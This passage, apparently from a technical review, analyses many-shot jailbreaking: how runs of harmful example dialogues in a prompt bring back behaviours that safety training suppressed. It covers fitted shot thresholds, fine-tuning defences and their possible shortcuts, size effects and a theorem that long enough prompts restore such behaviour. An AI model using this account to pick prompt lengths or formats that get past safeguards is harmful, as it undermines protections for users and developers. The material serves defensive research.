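On set 1, about half of the slope remained after fine-tuning, so Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the behavior would return at around 256 shots. On the other three tests, the line was flat or sloped the other way. Where it sloped the other way, more bad examples made a bad answer less likely. Oddly, the slope persisted most on set 1, which was in the training data, but was flat or reversed on two sets that were not.

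The starting levels changed much less consistently than in the 2024 study. With the standard markers, the fitted NLL at one shot rose from 1.07 to 1.25 on set 1 and from 2.10 to 2.26 on insults, but fell from 1.48 to 1.43 on set 2 and from 1.54 to 1.43 on set 3. This is close to the opposite of Anil and colleagues' result, in which only the starting level changed.

The model's answers changed along with the NLLs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the fine-tuned model's answers at the largest number of shots. It found 2%, 1% and 4% of them inappropriate on the three sets of harmful requests, and none inappropriate in the insult test. For the original model, the shares ranged from 21% to 96%.

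However, the slope alone doesn't show whether a behavior will appear at a given number of shots, because that also depends on the height of the line. With substitute labels, the original model still had a clearly negative slope on set 1, yet only 1% of its answers to that set were inappropriate at 48 shots. The NLL had fallen, but not far enough for the behavior to appear.

Fine-tuning appeared to do little harm to ordinary in-context learning, since the fine-tuned model still matched the original on the digit-labeling task. But the training data included number-sequence puzzles in the same prompt format to preserve this ability, which makes the result somewhat less reassuring. On MT-Bench, a two-turn conversation test, the original scored 7.85 and the fine-tuned model 7.73, a difference well within the margin of error. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded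 harmful. But when two judging models compared replies at the end of long, harmless conversations, both preferred the original more than twice as often. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to the fine-tuned model's plainer style, with fewer lists and explanations.

### How training could remove the evidence

The Bayesian law suggests an untested way for the slope to vanish while the model's knowledge stays intact. The law assumes that the examples and the next answer come from the same source. If the fine-tuned model instead treats the dialogue in the prompt as a script the user pasted in, a rude script is equally likely whether the assistant about to answer is polite or rude. Each shot then provides no evidence about which one will answer, so the slope is zero even if the prior is unchanged. If training also teaches the model that such scripts usually precede a refusal, each extra example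 counts against the behavior, which would produce the reversed slopes.

Another of Ackerman and Panickssery's experiments fits this explanation. In the main study, they trained the model only on the final, well-behaved reply. In a variant, they also trained it to predict some of the scripted bad replies inside the prompt, which should make those replies less surprising. The slopes became much flatter. The model's answers looked good, but they did not pursue the variant because they feared the model might be learning the bad behavior.

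### Why the two results differ

The amount of training does not explain the difference. Anil and colleagues used up to a billion tokens, while 4,000 examples of at most 8,192 tokens each total no more than 33 million.

Ackerman and Panickssery write that without the examples with substitute labels in its training data, the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set. Having to resist fake dialogues in many formats may have forced the model to learn something more general than a reaction to one format, but it may still have learned a shortcut. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) found that fine-tuned models that seemed to distinguish system text from user text were often relying on shortcuts, such as the type of task or how near the text was to the start of the prompt. More varied training data removed only some of these shortcuts. By analogy, the Llama model might have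 learned to recognize a long run of question-and-answer pairs on harmful topics and to refuse whatever follows. A model that did this would pass every test in the study, including the digit task, which looks nothing like such a dialogue. A harmless persona, such as an assistant that answers everything in rhyme, would make a better test. If the fine-tuned model still picked up the rhymes from examples but ignored the insults, the shortcut would have to be narrow.

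The effect of changing speaker labels also differs between models. Anil and colleagues found that it shifted Claude 2.0's starting level for insults but not its slope, and gave no protection. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same kind of change flattened the slope on all three sets of harmful requests before any fine-tuning. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that small models have trouble following unfamiliar labels, and they expect that in larger models relabeling will protect less and fine-tuning will have a greater advantage over it. Neither study fine-tuned a larger model in this way.

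Prompt length may also explain part of the difference between the two studies' results. The 2024 study trained on up to 10 shots and tested on up to 30, while the 2025 study tested only lengths it had also trained on, apart from the shortest. A model can learn to ignore the first 48 examples and still respond to the next 500. Prompt length can't explain the whole difference, because Anil and colleagues fitted their slope from one shot upward, and the lower end of the curve should have bent if training had flattened it at 10 shots or fewer. But it does limit what the flat lines from 2025 can show. Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the NLL might start to fall at longer lengths, and reply that the 2024 study saw no change of slope up to hundreds of shots. Those models hadn't had this kind of training, however, so their steady slopes are weak evidence that a slope flattened by training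 will stay flat. Kim and colleagues have since run Llama models at 128,000 tokens, so testing the fine-tuned model at that scale would be feasible.

More recent comparisons of training methods have not always measured the slope. Chen and colleagues compared their defense, which does not change the model's weights, with MTSA and MUSE, two methods that fine-tune a model on curated safety data. They scored all three methods by success rate, but a lower success rate at a given number of shots could come from a higher starting level, a flatter slope or a higher floor.

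## How the number of examples varies with model size and family

Similarly trained models can still have different shot thresholds because one is larger or because a different company built it. In 2024 Anil and colleagues concluded that suppressed behaviors return after fewer shots in larger models, and they expected the problem to get worse with scale unless developers solved it without harming the models' other abilities. Comparisons within a single model family mostly support their conclusion. Comparisons between families often suggest the opposite, but they are much harder to interpret.

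### Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, or weights. Anil and colleagues tested five models from the Claude 2.0 family, labeled from "tiny" to "huge", all of which had gone through reinforcement learning. For each model, they fitted a power law relating the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers to the number of in-context examples, or shots. Larger models had steeper slopes, so they needed fewer shots to reach a given probability of a harmful answer.

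A difference in slope can greatly change the number of shots needed. In the earlier example, halving the slope from 0.8 to 0.4 raised the threshold from 12 shots to 140. The paper doesn't report the sizes of the five models or numerical values for their fitted slopes, so readers can see the direction of the effect but can't calculate how many fewer shots a model ten times larger would need.

It is also unclear which behavior the result describes. The plot probably shows personality questions, because its NLLs lie roughly between 0.1 and 1, as one-word answers would produce, whereas Claude 2.0's NLLs for insults were above 100. The main text refers readers to an appendix for the same comparison on insults, but the appendix has plots only for psychopathy and two ordinary question sets. The claim that larger models have steeper slopes may therefore rest on yes/no questions alone.

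### A law with size as a second variable

The appendix describes a different pattern in an older family of Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. Here Anil and colleagues fitted one formula to all the sizes at once, with n for the number of shots and N for the number of parameters:

NLL(n, N) = C_n · (1 + n/n_c)^(−α_n) + C_N · (1 + N/N_c)^(−α_N)

The first term is the bounded power law, and it is the same for every model. The second term takes the place of the floor F, and it shrinks as the model grows. In this law every size has the same slope, α_n, and a larger model differs only in having a lower floor. Writing F(N) for the second term and solving for the threshold at a target NLL of L gives

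n* = n_c · [(C_n / (L − F(N)))^(1/α_n) − 1]

The table applies this to a yes/no answer that has to reach a probability of one half (L = 0.69). The constants are invented for illustration. The values C_n = 5, α_n = 0.8 and n_c = 10 are the same as in the earlier example of the bounded law, and the others are C_N = 2, α_N = 0.5 and N_c = 1 billion.

| Parameters | Floor | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.41 | never |
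| 10 billion | 0.60 | about 1,600 shots |
| 50 billion | 0.28 | about 220 shots |
| 400 billion | 0.10 | about 135 shots |
| no limit | 0 | about 109 shots |

Anil and colleagues used the formula to draw equivalence plots, where each line joins combinations of size and shots that give the same NLL. They describe the changes in size and shots along a line as proportional, but the formula doesn't imply a constant ratio between them. In the table, going from 10 to 50 billion parameters cuts the threshold about sevenfold, while the eightfold increase from 50 to 400 billion cuts it by less than 40%. Below some size, no number of shots is enough to reach the same NLL.

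The formula fitted the older models accurately on TruthfulQA and on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, but did not seem to hold on the psychopathy questions.

### Why the two results differ

A formula with one slope for every model worked on TruthfulQA and GSM8K, which should not have happened if slopes always grew with model size. The formula failed on psychopathy, as one would expect if larger models had steeper slopes there. So the two results disagree about whether the slope depends on size in general, but they may well agree about personality questions.

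The kind of task may explain the difference. A small model that can't do arithmetic will give the right answer to a math problem a low probability however many solved examples it is shown, so size would naturally affect the floor. Most models can answer "yes" to a question about psychopathy without any such skill, so the floor is near zero at every size and any effect of size must appear elsewhere in the curve.

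The choice of formula can also create a difference in slope. If two models both have C = 5 and α = 0.8, but one has no floor and the other has a floor of 1, a straight line through their NLLs at 4 and 32 shots on logarithmic axes has a slope of 0.8 for the first and 0.34 for the second, although the examples affect both models equally. A researcher who left out the floor would conclude that the second model learns more slowly from examples. This probably doesn't explain the Claude 2.0 result, since NLLs that fall to around 0.1 leave little room for a floor.

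Different priors are a better candidate explanation. Suppose two models gain 0.1 nats of evidence from each example, but the odds against the suppressed persona start at 10 to 1 in one and 1,000 to 1 in the other. Under the Bayesian law, the apparent slope between 4 and 32 examples is 0.86 for the first and 0.27 for the second. If post-training had suppressed the behavior less thoroughly in the larger Claude models, they would have had steeper lines even if each example carried the same evidence at every size. Fitting the Bayesian law to all five models would show whether they differ in their priors or in the evidence they gain per example, provided the prompts were long enough to pass the threshold in each model.

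The two families' training histories may also matter. Anil and colleagues do not say whether the older models had gone through reinforcement learning, as the Claude 2.0 models had.

### Size in networks with a known history

Experiments on small networks somewhat support the idea that the same post-training suppresses a behavior less in a larger model. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned networks of 22 to 114 million parameters and found that the prior jumped after more data in the larger ones, while the networks' knowledge changed after about the same amount at every size. They concluded that fine-tuning changes the prior more in small models.

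The small and large networks' priors jump at different points, and between those points the same fine-tuning would suppress a behavior strongly in one network and hardly at all in the other. If fine-tuning lowered a suppressed task's prior to 10⁻⁶ in a small model but only to 10⁻⁴ in a large one, the thresholds at 0.1 nats per shot would be 138 and 92 shots. Arora and colleagues also found that longer examples raised the learning efficiency κ most in the larger networks, which would lower their thresholds further, other things being equal.

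These results depend on how the researchers trained the networks. Xie and colleagues had given networks of every size the same number of passes through the data, so a network with a fifth of the parameters got roughly a fifth of the computation. Arora and colleagues instead gave each network about the same total computation, with more passes for the smaller ones. They also ran the equal-passes version for comparison. The table shows each network's loss on text it had not trained on, where lower loss means better predictions.

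| Layers | Parameters | Loss, equal passes | Loss, equal computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22 million | 1.382 | 1.341 |
| 4 | 29 million | 1.355 | 1.333 |
| 8 | 58 million | 1.336 | 1.330 |
| 12 | 86 million | 1.332 | 1.330 |
| 16 | 114 million | 1.332 | 1.330 |

When the networks trained for the same number of passes over the data, the smallest had not finished learning. Their knowledge of the sources changed much faster than that of the large networks when Arora and colleagues fine-tuned them, which made fine-tuning look more superficial in large models than it was. Training the networks with the same amount of computation instead removed most of that difference, but the difference in the prior remained.

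The same problem was extreme with direct preference optimization. In the smaller networks trained with equal passes, the probability of text from the favored source collapsed completely, and the average fitting errors for the four laws were above 27,000, compared with about 0.08 when training used equal computation.

The networks were originally trained with equal computation and then received the same fine-tuning sets, but processing a given set takes the largest network about five times as much computation as the smallest. The larger networks therefore had more fine-tuning computation relative to their original training, and their priors still moved later, which makes the result more convincing. However, the networks differed only in depth, and the largest had just five times as many parameters as the smallest, which is too narrow a range to support predictions about models with hundreds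 of billions.

The same distortion could affect the Claude 2.0 comparison. Anil and colleagues do not report how much training each of the five models received, so some of the difference they attribute to size could exist because the smaller models had learned less.

### Two sizes of Llama

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (November 2025, revised March 2026) has the clearest comparison of model sizes among openly available models. It tested Meta's Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters on personality questions. The larger model began to match the persona after a few examples, while smaller models often needed more. Both models come from the same developer and generation, which removes many of the differences that complicate other comparisons.

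This agrees with the Claude 2.0 result, but the paper shows its thresholds only in plots, so it gives no exact figure for the difference. The researchers also compressed the models' weights to 4-bit numbers to save computation, which may have affected the two model sizes differently, although their law predicted the larger model's answers as well as the smaller one's, with a correlation of 0.98 on held-out steering strengths.

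The threshold varied between behaviors, as it did in Claude 2.0. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adopted the narcissistic persona later than the other four personas in the main experiment. *Belief Dynamics* suggests that the narcissism examples give the model a weaker signal, since steering also had less effect on that persona. The model needed substantially more shots for the task with swapped sentiment labels than for the personas. A ranking of models by threshold therefore applies only to the behavior on which it was measured.

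### Comparisons between developers

The five models from 2023 all came close to 100% on the psychopathy questions, which is good evidence that the effect was not peculiar to one company's training. But this result is of little use for working out which model needed the fewest examples, because models with thresholds of 10 and 60 shots would look alike at 128. Llama 2's window of 4,096 tokens holds 128 shots only if they average 32 tokens or fewer, about the length of one short question and its answer, so the Llama 2 curve probably ends close to the window's limit.

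We can interpolate rough thresholds for harmful requests from the 2023 measurements by Wei and colleagues described earlier. The success rate on AdvBench passed 50% at about 6 shots for Vicuna, 9 for Llama-2, 10 for QWen and 11 for GPT-4. GPT-4 was the most resistant even though it was surely much larger than the other three, whereas within families the larger models are less resistant. In the 2026 measurements by Chen and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 were also more resistant than the two small open models.

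Neither comparison isolates the effect of size. A company with a very large model has also usually spent more on safety training, and if that training lowers the prior on the suppressed behavior far enough, it can outweigh any extra effect that examples have in larger models. Large models could therefore need fewer examples than small ones to return to a suppressed behavior after the same amount of post-training, but still need more in practice.

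Arora and colleagues covered the widest range of sizes, from 1 to 405 billion parameters. Their paper plots the curves for seven instruct models but doesn't tabulate the thresholds, which could have shown how the threshold changes with size. It does tabulate the Bayesian law's error for each model, measured in the same way as before.

| Model | Window (tokens) | Error, psychopathy | Error, harmful requests |
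|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 4,000 | 8% | 121% |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 4,000 | 10% | 83% |
| Gemma 7B | 4,000 | 8% | 42% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,000 | 4% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8,000 | 1% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8,000 | 1% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,192 | 1% | 35% |

A threshold computed from the law would be fairly reliable for the Llama models on psychopathy. On harmful requests, the errors are so large that estimated thresholds would mean little for most of the models, regardless of size.

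### What confounds these comparisons

The most basic obstacle to comparing models is the context window. The Gemma models in the study by Arora and colleagues had only 3,600 usable tokens, enough for about ten shots of the length used with Claude 2.0. Claude 2.0 needed about 95 or more shots before it answered half of the prohibited requests in any category, so a Gemma model with the same threshold would have looked completely safe in this test. If a behavior has not returned by the end of a ten-shot window, the threshold is best recorded as "more than ten shots". Recording the model as resistant would be a mistake, because the prompt may have been too short to bring the behavior back.

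The prompts also differed slightly between families because Arora and colleagues used each model's own chat format. Changing the speaker labels affected Claude 2.0 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct differently, as described earlier, so a difference between two families could come from the labels alone.

A family's name may also cover several models, which complicates comparison. Wei and colleagues tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and Anil and colleagues tested a preview version from November. The technical setup can vary too. Arora and colleagues ran six models on their own hardware with 16-bit numbers but used a hosting company's 8-bit version of the 405-billion-parameter model.

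Training data may be the hardest of these differences to detect. The personality questions have been public since 2022, so a newer model might have been trained on them or on discussions of them. If so, it might recognize the test from a few examples, which would look like faster learning. Developers rarely publish enough about their data for outsiders to check.

Post-training can also change how a model of a given size responds to examples. Arora and colleagues fitted the learning efficiency κ for the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. In the instruct model, κ was 2.4 times lower on two of the personality tests, 4.2 times lower on the third, narcissism, and 2.3 times higher on harmful requests. We can't tell from κ alone which version needed fewer shots, because the evidence per shot also depends on P+ and P−, and the fitted P+ on the personality tests was nearly 1 for the instruct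 model and about 0.5 to 0.6 for the base model. Still, κ differed severalfold between two models with the same original training and number of parameters. A similar difference between models from companies with undisclosed recipes therefore can't be attributed to size.

A fairer test would compare several sizes of one model, all with identical post-training data, on the same questions in the same format, lengthening the prompts until each model crosses the threshold. Developers are in the best position to do this because they know the models' sizes and training recipes and can read the probabilities directly. They could publish the curves in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests.

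### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can vary how much computation they use to do so. In January 2025, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini against a variety of attacks. More reasoning made both models more robust. In many cases the share of successful attacks tended to zero as computation increased, though there were important exceptions. The researchers had not trained the models against the attacks, and they increased the amount of reasoning in the same way for every attack.

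The laws discussed so far treat the shot curve as a property of a model's weights, but here the probability of a bad answer fell while the weights stayed the same. For a reasoning model, that probability depends on both the number of shots n and the amount of reasoning t, so each value of t has its own threshold. If the probability falls to zero as t grows, for every n, then enough reasoning raises the threshold above any given number of shots. At any fixed t, however, more shots could still bring the behavior back. All of this applies to examples in the prompt only if they behave like most attacks and not like the exceptions.

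The Bayesian law gives a rough estimate of how large the shift could be. If a stretch of reasoning made the helpful persona ten times as probable relative to the suppressed one, it would raise the threshold by 23 shots at 0.1 nats per shot. But the reasoning could also work in a way the law leaves out, such as by leading the model to notice that the prompt is designed to change its behavior.

Extra reasoning may help some model families far more than others. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that it helps most when a model is already robust. The paper proposes that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data, because the model can then apply the safety instructions it has learned. Consistent with this, reasoning began to help a less robust model when the attacks were weakened to bring them closer to its training data. Some of these experiments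 used attacks on images, so applying the result to long prompts of examples is speculative. If it does apply, reasoning would widen the gap between well-trained and poorly trained families, and it might help any model less as the prompt grows longer and less like ordinary conversation.

### How the threshold has moved

Thresholds for harmful requests appear to have risen over time in large commercial models. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 passed 50% at about 11 shots, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, released in 2025, was still near 11% at 256. But Claude 2.0, released a month after that version of GPT-4, needed from about 95 to more than 205 shots, depending on the category. In this small sample, the developer made as much difference as two years of progress, though the studies used different requests and judges. None of them tested a model released in 2026.

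The table collects the measurements that bear on size. "Plotted only" means that the paper shows the curves without giving the numbers.

| Study | Models | Behavior | Threshold or slope | Effect of larger size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Three open models of about 7 billion parameters; GPT-4 | Harmful requests | 50% at about 6 to 11 shots | Higher threshold, but recipes differ |
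| Anil and colleagues | Five sizes, Claude 2.0 family | Probably personality questions | Slopes plotted only | Steeper slope, fewer shots |
| Anil and colleagues | Older family, up to 52 billion | TruthfulQA, GSM8K | Same slope at every size | Lower floor, fewer shots |
| Anil and colleagues | Older family, up to 52 billion | Psychopathy | Plotted only; the two-variable law fails | Fewer shots |
| Anil and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B | Psychopathy | Near 100% beyond 128 shots | Hidden by the ceiling |
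| Arora and colleagues | Networks of 22 to 114 million | Artificial sources | No thresholds given | Prior moves after more fine-tuning |
| Arora and colleagues | Gemma and Llama, 1 to 405 billion | Personality questions, harmful requests | Plotted only | Not reported |
| *Belief Dynamics* | Llama 3.1, 8 and 70 billion | Personality questions | A few shots at 70 billion, often more at 8 billion | Fewer shots |
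| *Belief Dynamics* | Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B | Personality questions | Plotted only | Sizes too similar to compare |
| Chen and colleagues | Two open models of 7 and 8 billion; Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 | Harmful requests | 11% and 12% at 256 shots for the larger two | Lower success rate, but recipes differ |
| Zaremba and colleagues | o1-preview, o1-mini | Various attacks | Success often tends to zero with more reasoning | Study varied reasoning, not size |

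## The argument that enough examples always bring the behavior back

Measurements on particular models can't establish that every model would behave the same way, but a proof could. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues offered one in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), about a year before Anil and colleagues published their shot curves. They claim that if a model has any nonzero probability of showing a behavior, some prompt will bring that behavior out, and that the probability rises with the length of the prompt. If so, training that makes a behavior rare without removing it can't make a model safe against prompts of unlimited length.

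### The theorem and its proof

Wolf and colleagues assume that every sentence has a score between −1 and +1 for a behavior such as politeness, with −1 the worst. A model's expected score after a prompt is the average score of the sentences it might write next. They call the model misalignable to a level t below zero if, for any margin ε, some prompt brings its expected score below t + ε.

They then split the model's probabilities for whole texts into the kind of mixture that Wei and colleagues used, with a badly behaved source H and a well-behaved source S:

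P = ρH + (1 − ρ)S

Here ρ is the weight of H before any prompt. Two conditions apply to H. Its expected score must be t or lower whatever text comes before. It must also stay distinguishable from S, which means that when H writes a text, each new sentence is on average more probable under H than under S by more than g nats, however long the text already is. (The paper writes α, β and γ for ρ, g and t.)

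Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees a prompt that takes the expected score below t + ε and has a length, in sentences, of

n = (1/g) × (ln(1/ρ) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

The proof starts by sampling a text s of n sentences from H. The logarithm of H(s)/S(s) is the sum of the logarithms for the individual sentences, so its average over such texts exceeds gn. At least one text must have a logarithm at least as large as this average, and that text is more than e^(gn) times as probable under H as under S.

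That text becomes the prompt. By the rule for conditional probability, the weight of H after reading it is

1 / (1 + ((1 − ρ)/ρ) × S(s)/H(s))

which approaches one as S(s)/H(s) shrinks. Because scores lie between −1 and +1, the model's expected score can differ from H's by at most 2 × ((1 − ρ)/ρ) × S(s)/H(s). Setting S(s)/H(s) below ρε/4 makes this difference smaller than ε, and solving for n gives the formula. A ratio of ρε/2 would be enough, which would turn ln 4 into ln 2 and reproduce the formula of Wei and colleagues exactly.

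Further theorems cover common safeguards. If the developer puts well-behaved text before the user's, the length of the user's text must grow in proportion to it. If the system samples N answers and returns the best-behaved one, the user needs only (ln N)/g more sentences. In a conversation, the model's polite replies count as evidence for S, so the user needs more text in total than in a single prompt.

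The theorem guarantees that one suitable text exists, while a shot curve averages over many texts. An extension partly closes this gap by also assuming a limit on how much the evidence varies from text to text. With the values that Wolf and colleagues estimated for one model (20 nats per sentence, with a variance of 50), at least nine in ten texts of more than five sentences from H would be enough to bring the behavior back.

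### What the measurements behind it show

They obtained these values from Llama 2 13B chat, a 2023 model from Meta. Nobody can extract H from a real network, so they used a copy of the model fine-tuned to show the behavior as a stand-in. Across the Llama models and two behaviors, "agreeableness" and "anti-immigration", they estimated ln(1/ρ) at 18 to 30, a prior of about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹³, and the evidence at 5 to 20 nats per sentence. With ε = 0.1, the theorem then requires between one and seven sentences. In the experiment, the chat model moved toward the stand-in after about three.

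These figures are far from the 0.1 nats per shot used in earlier examples. One reason may be that fine-tuning a copy on a few hundred similar statements gives it a distinctive vocabulary and style. The original model would then assign a low probability to each of the copy's sentences, even if the sentence expressed nothing objectionable.

Two of the experiments are also in tension. To estimate the evidence per sentence, Wolf and colleagues needed the chat model to play the part of S, so they arranged the sentences in a layout that the chat model resisted. In that layout, the gap between the two models stayed at about 20 nats per sentence or more as the prompt grew. But if the stand-in were a component of the chat model with a prior of 10⁻¹³, two such sentences would have closed the gap. So in that layout the stand-in was either not part of the chat model's distribution or a much smaller part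 than the estimates imply. The researchers acknowledge that their stand-ins are only approximations.

They also found that each sentence provided about five times less evidence in the base model than in the chat model. They conjecture that reinforcement learning lowers the prior of a bad behavior but makes the behavior easier to distinguish. One reason comes from the Bayesian law, in which the evidence per shot depends on ln(P+/P−), where P− is the rate at which the polite assistant shows the behavior. If training cuts that rate from 1% to 0.01%, each example of the behavior, such as an insult, gives 4.6 more nats of evidence that someone else is speaking.

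### Does the behavior keep a non-zero probability?

Apart from rounding, the softmax function never outputs exactly zero, so a language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero. Many systems sample only from the most probable tokens, which sets the probability of all the others to zero. But a suppressed behavior becomes possible again once examples make it probable enough to pass the cutoff.

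The theorem applies only if H has a fixed positive weight in the distribution over whole texts, however long they are. A positive probability for each bad answer is not enough, so it does not follow that no behavior is ever removed.

A model could insult one user in a million, however many insults are already in the prompt. Insults would always remain possible, but adding examples would never make them more likely. Under this model, a run of n insults has probability 10^(−6n), while under an H that always insults it has probability one. Since ρH(s) can't exceed P(s), ρ can be at most 10^(−6n). For this to hold for texts of any length, ρ must be zero.

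A model can therefore have a true zero in the theorem's sense even if it gives insults some probability, as long as each insult in the context leaves the probability of another unchanged. Its shot curve would be flat. Training that flattens the slope, as Ackerman and Panickssery's appeared to do within the range they tested, is aimed at this kind of zero.

In a finite context window, H can always be given a positive weight. If the window holds 100 shots, the same model can be written as a mixture in which H has a weight of 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. Each insult multiplies the odds of H by a million, so the odds become even only at the hundredth shot, where the window ends. The theorem is still true, but we learn nothing useful about this model from it.

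If the weight ρ is small but does not depend on the length, the probability of the behavior stays below one half throughout a window of N shots only if ln(1/ρ) is greater than about gN. At 0.1 nats per shot, ρ must be below 10⁻⁴³ for a window of 1,000 shots and below 10⁻⁸⁷ for 2,000. Reinforcement learning alone is unlikely to make ρ that small, because it adjusts the model according to answers the model samples. Once the behavior has stopped appearing among millions of samples, training no longer pushes it lower.

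### Does the model update as a Bayesian would?

The weight of H in the proof changes by the ordinary rule for conditional probability. Any model that assigns probabilities to text one token at a time automatically satisfies this rule for its own distribution, so the theorem does not require the network to do explicit statistical reasoning.

The formulas of Wei and colleagues and Arora and colleagues, which predict a number of shots, also assume that the order of the examples makes no difference. Researchers can test this assumption.

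Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested language models for the martingale property, which every Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. Suppose such a learner has read 50 coin flips and gives heads a 70% chance on the next. If it then invents 25 more flips and predicts the one after those, its prediction in a single run may be above or below 70%, but the average over many runs must stay at 70%, because it can't learn anything about the coin from flips it made up. A model that clearly fails this test is therefore not a Bayesian learner of this kind, whatever its prior.

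They gave models simulated data, let them generate more, and compared the results with the 95% range for a Bayesian reference model. The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4.

| Data | Items read | Items generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the range; GPT-4 outside it for two of three coins |
| Coin flips | 50 | 100 | More frequent deviations |
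| Numbers from a bell curve | 100 | 50 | Every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly outside |
| Invented patient records | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both outside |

GPT-3.5 also deviated from the reference model in other settings of the bell-curve experiment. In another test, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's as the number of flips in the prompt grew. Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

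The long sequences are the weakest part of this evidence, as the paper partly acknowledges. If a model has a 1% chance of slipping at each step, it has a 22% chance of slipping at least once in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. A model that is nearly Bayesian at each step can therefore fail badly over a long run. The paper's main tests use short runs for this reason, and most models passed those tests on coin flips.

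Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) studied the updates directly in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* and reached a more favorable conclusion. They asked open models to predict a coin flip in 50 different wordings, and every model favored heads from the start. Telling a base model that the coin was biased barely helped, since it still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Showing it example flips worked better. Three examples improved the predictions a lot, though 100 did not make them fully accurate.

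They then changed the coin halfway, so that the first 50 flips came up heads 75% of the time and the last 50 only 25%. An ordinary Bayesian model, which counts every flip equally, adapted more slowly than the language models did. A modified version fitted much better. It multiplies its running counts by a discount d before adding each new flip, so older flips count for less and less. The table gives the fitted discounts for the three language models tested both before and after instruction tuning.

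| Model | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 0.91 |

A discount of d gives a model a memory of about 1/(1 − d) flips, which is eight for the Llama base model and two for its instruct version. Gupta and colleagues write that instruction tuning generally lowers the discount, but it does so in only two of the three pairs of base and instruct models.

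If a discount like this applied to personas, it could make the behavior return sooner or prevent it from returning. With a prior of 10⁻⁶ and evidence of 0.1 nats per shot, the odds become even after about 138 shots without a discount. With d = 0.88 applied to both the prior and the evidence, as in the coin model, the examples gradually erase the effect of safety training, and the odds become even after about 22 shots. If the discount applies only to the evidence, the total never exceeds 0.1/(1 − 0.88), or about 0.8 nats, and the behavior never returns.

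Neither version fits the shot curves well when it uses the coin-flip discounts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would have a memory of about two examples, so its curve should level off within a few shots. But in Ackerman and Panickssery's tests, it still rarely gave harmful answers at four shots and often gave them in the longest prompts. The coin-flip discounts evidently measure how a model tracks a changing frequency, which may have little to do with how it infers what kind of assistant is speaking.

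More recent tests also find approximate updating with systematic errors. In *BayesBench* (2026), models saw 100 coin flips, one per turn. Their predictions usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to even odds and larger ones often became too confident. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof by Xie and colleagues applies to an ideal predictor under stated assumptions, not to arbitrary prompts.

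Chen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how the order of examples affects suppressed behaviors. They placed one example refusal among 32 harmful examples and measured the attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HarmBench. The rate was 63.5% without the refusal, 58.0% with it at the start and 42.5% with it in the middle. If order did not matter, the last two rates would be about equal. Placing the refusal at the end of the prompt cut the rate to 4.2%, but this isn't a clean comparison because the refusal then came after the final question.

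### Examples as a step of fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues argue instead that reading harmful examples changes the network's activations in roughly the way that fine-tuning on them would, although the weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that makes the harmful answers more probable. Earlier theoretical work showed that simplified attention layers can carry out steps of this kind.

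Their derivation treats the activation Z for the final question as a function of the weights θ and asks how it would change after one such step. For N examples with losses L₁ to L_N and a step size η, a first-order approximation gives

ΔZ ≈ −(η/N) × (sum over i of ∇Z · ∇L_i)

They present the activation drift described earlier, toward the harmless side as shots accumulate, as a sign of this process.

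The formula doesn't prove as much as the paper claims. It defines the activation after reading the examples as the activation after a fine-tuning step, so it assumes the equivalence it is supposed to establish. It also divides by N, the number of examples, so doubling the number of similar examples leaves the average gradient about the same, and the predicted shift grows only if the step size does. The steady drift is evidence that examples have a cumulative effect, but a Bayesian model whose posterior is updated by each example would also predict a drift.

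The two accounts differ on what happens to a behavior that training has fully removed. In the Bayesian account, examples only shift probability among sources the model already knows, so a source with a prior of zero stays at zero. Fine-tuning can teach a network something new, and if examples act in the same way, enough of them could bring back a behavior with a prior of zero. Xie and colleagues' small networks failed on sources missing from their training, which favors the Bayesian account, at least at that scale. The fine-tuning account more easily explains why a refusal in the middle of the prompt had more effect than one at the start, since later training steps can partly undo earlier ones.

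The fine-tuning account also doesn't carry over the theorem's guarantee. It has no ρ and no rule that each tenfold drop in the prior requires a fixed number of additional examples. Under this account, whether enough examples always succeed would depend on whether the steps stay the same size or shrink as the prompt grows.

### Does each example count as evidence?

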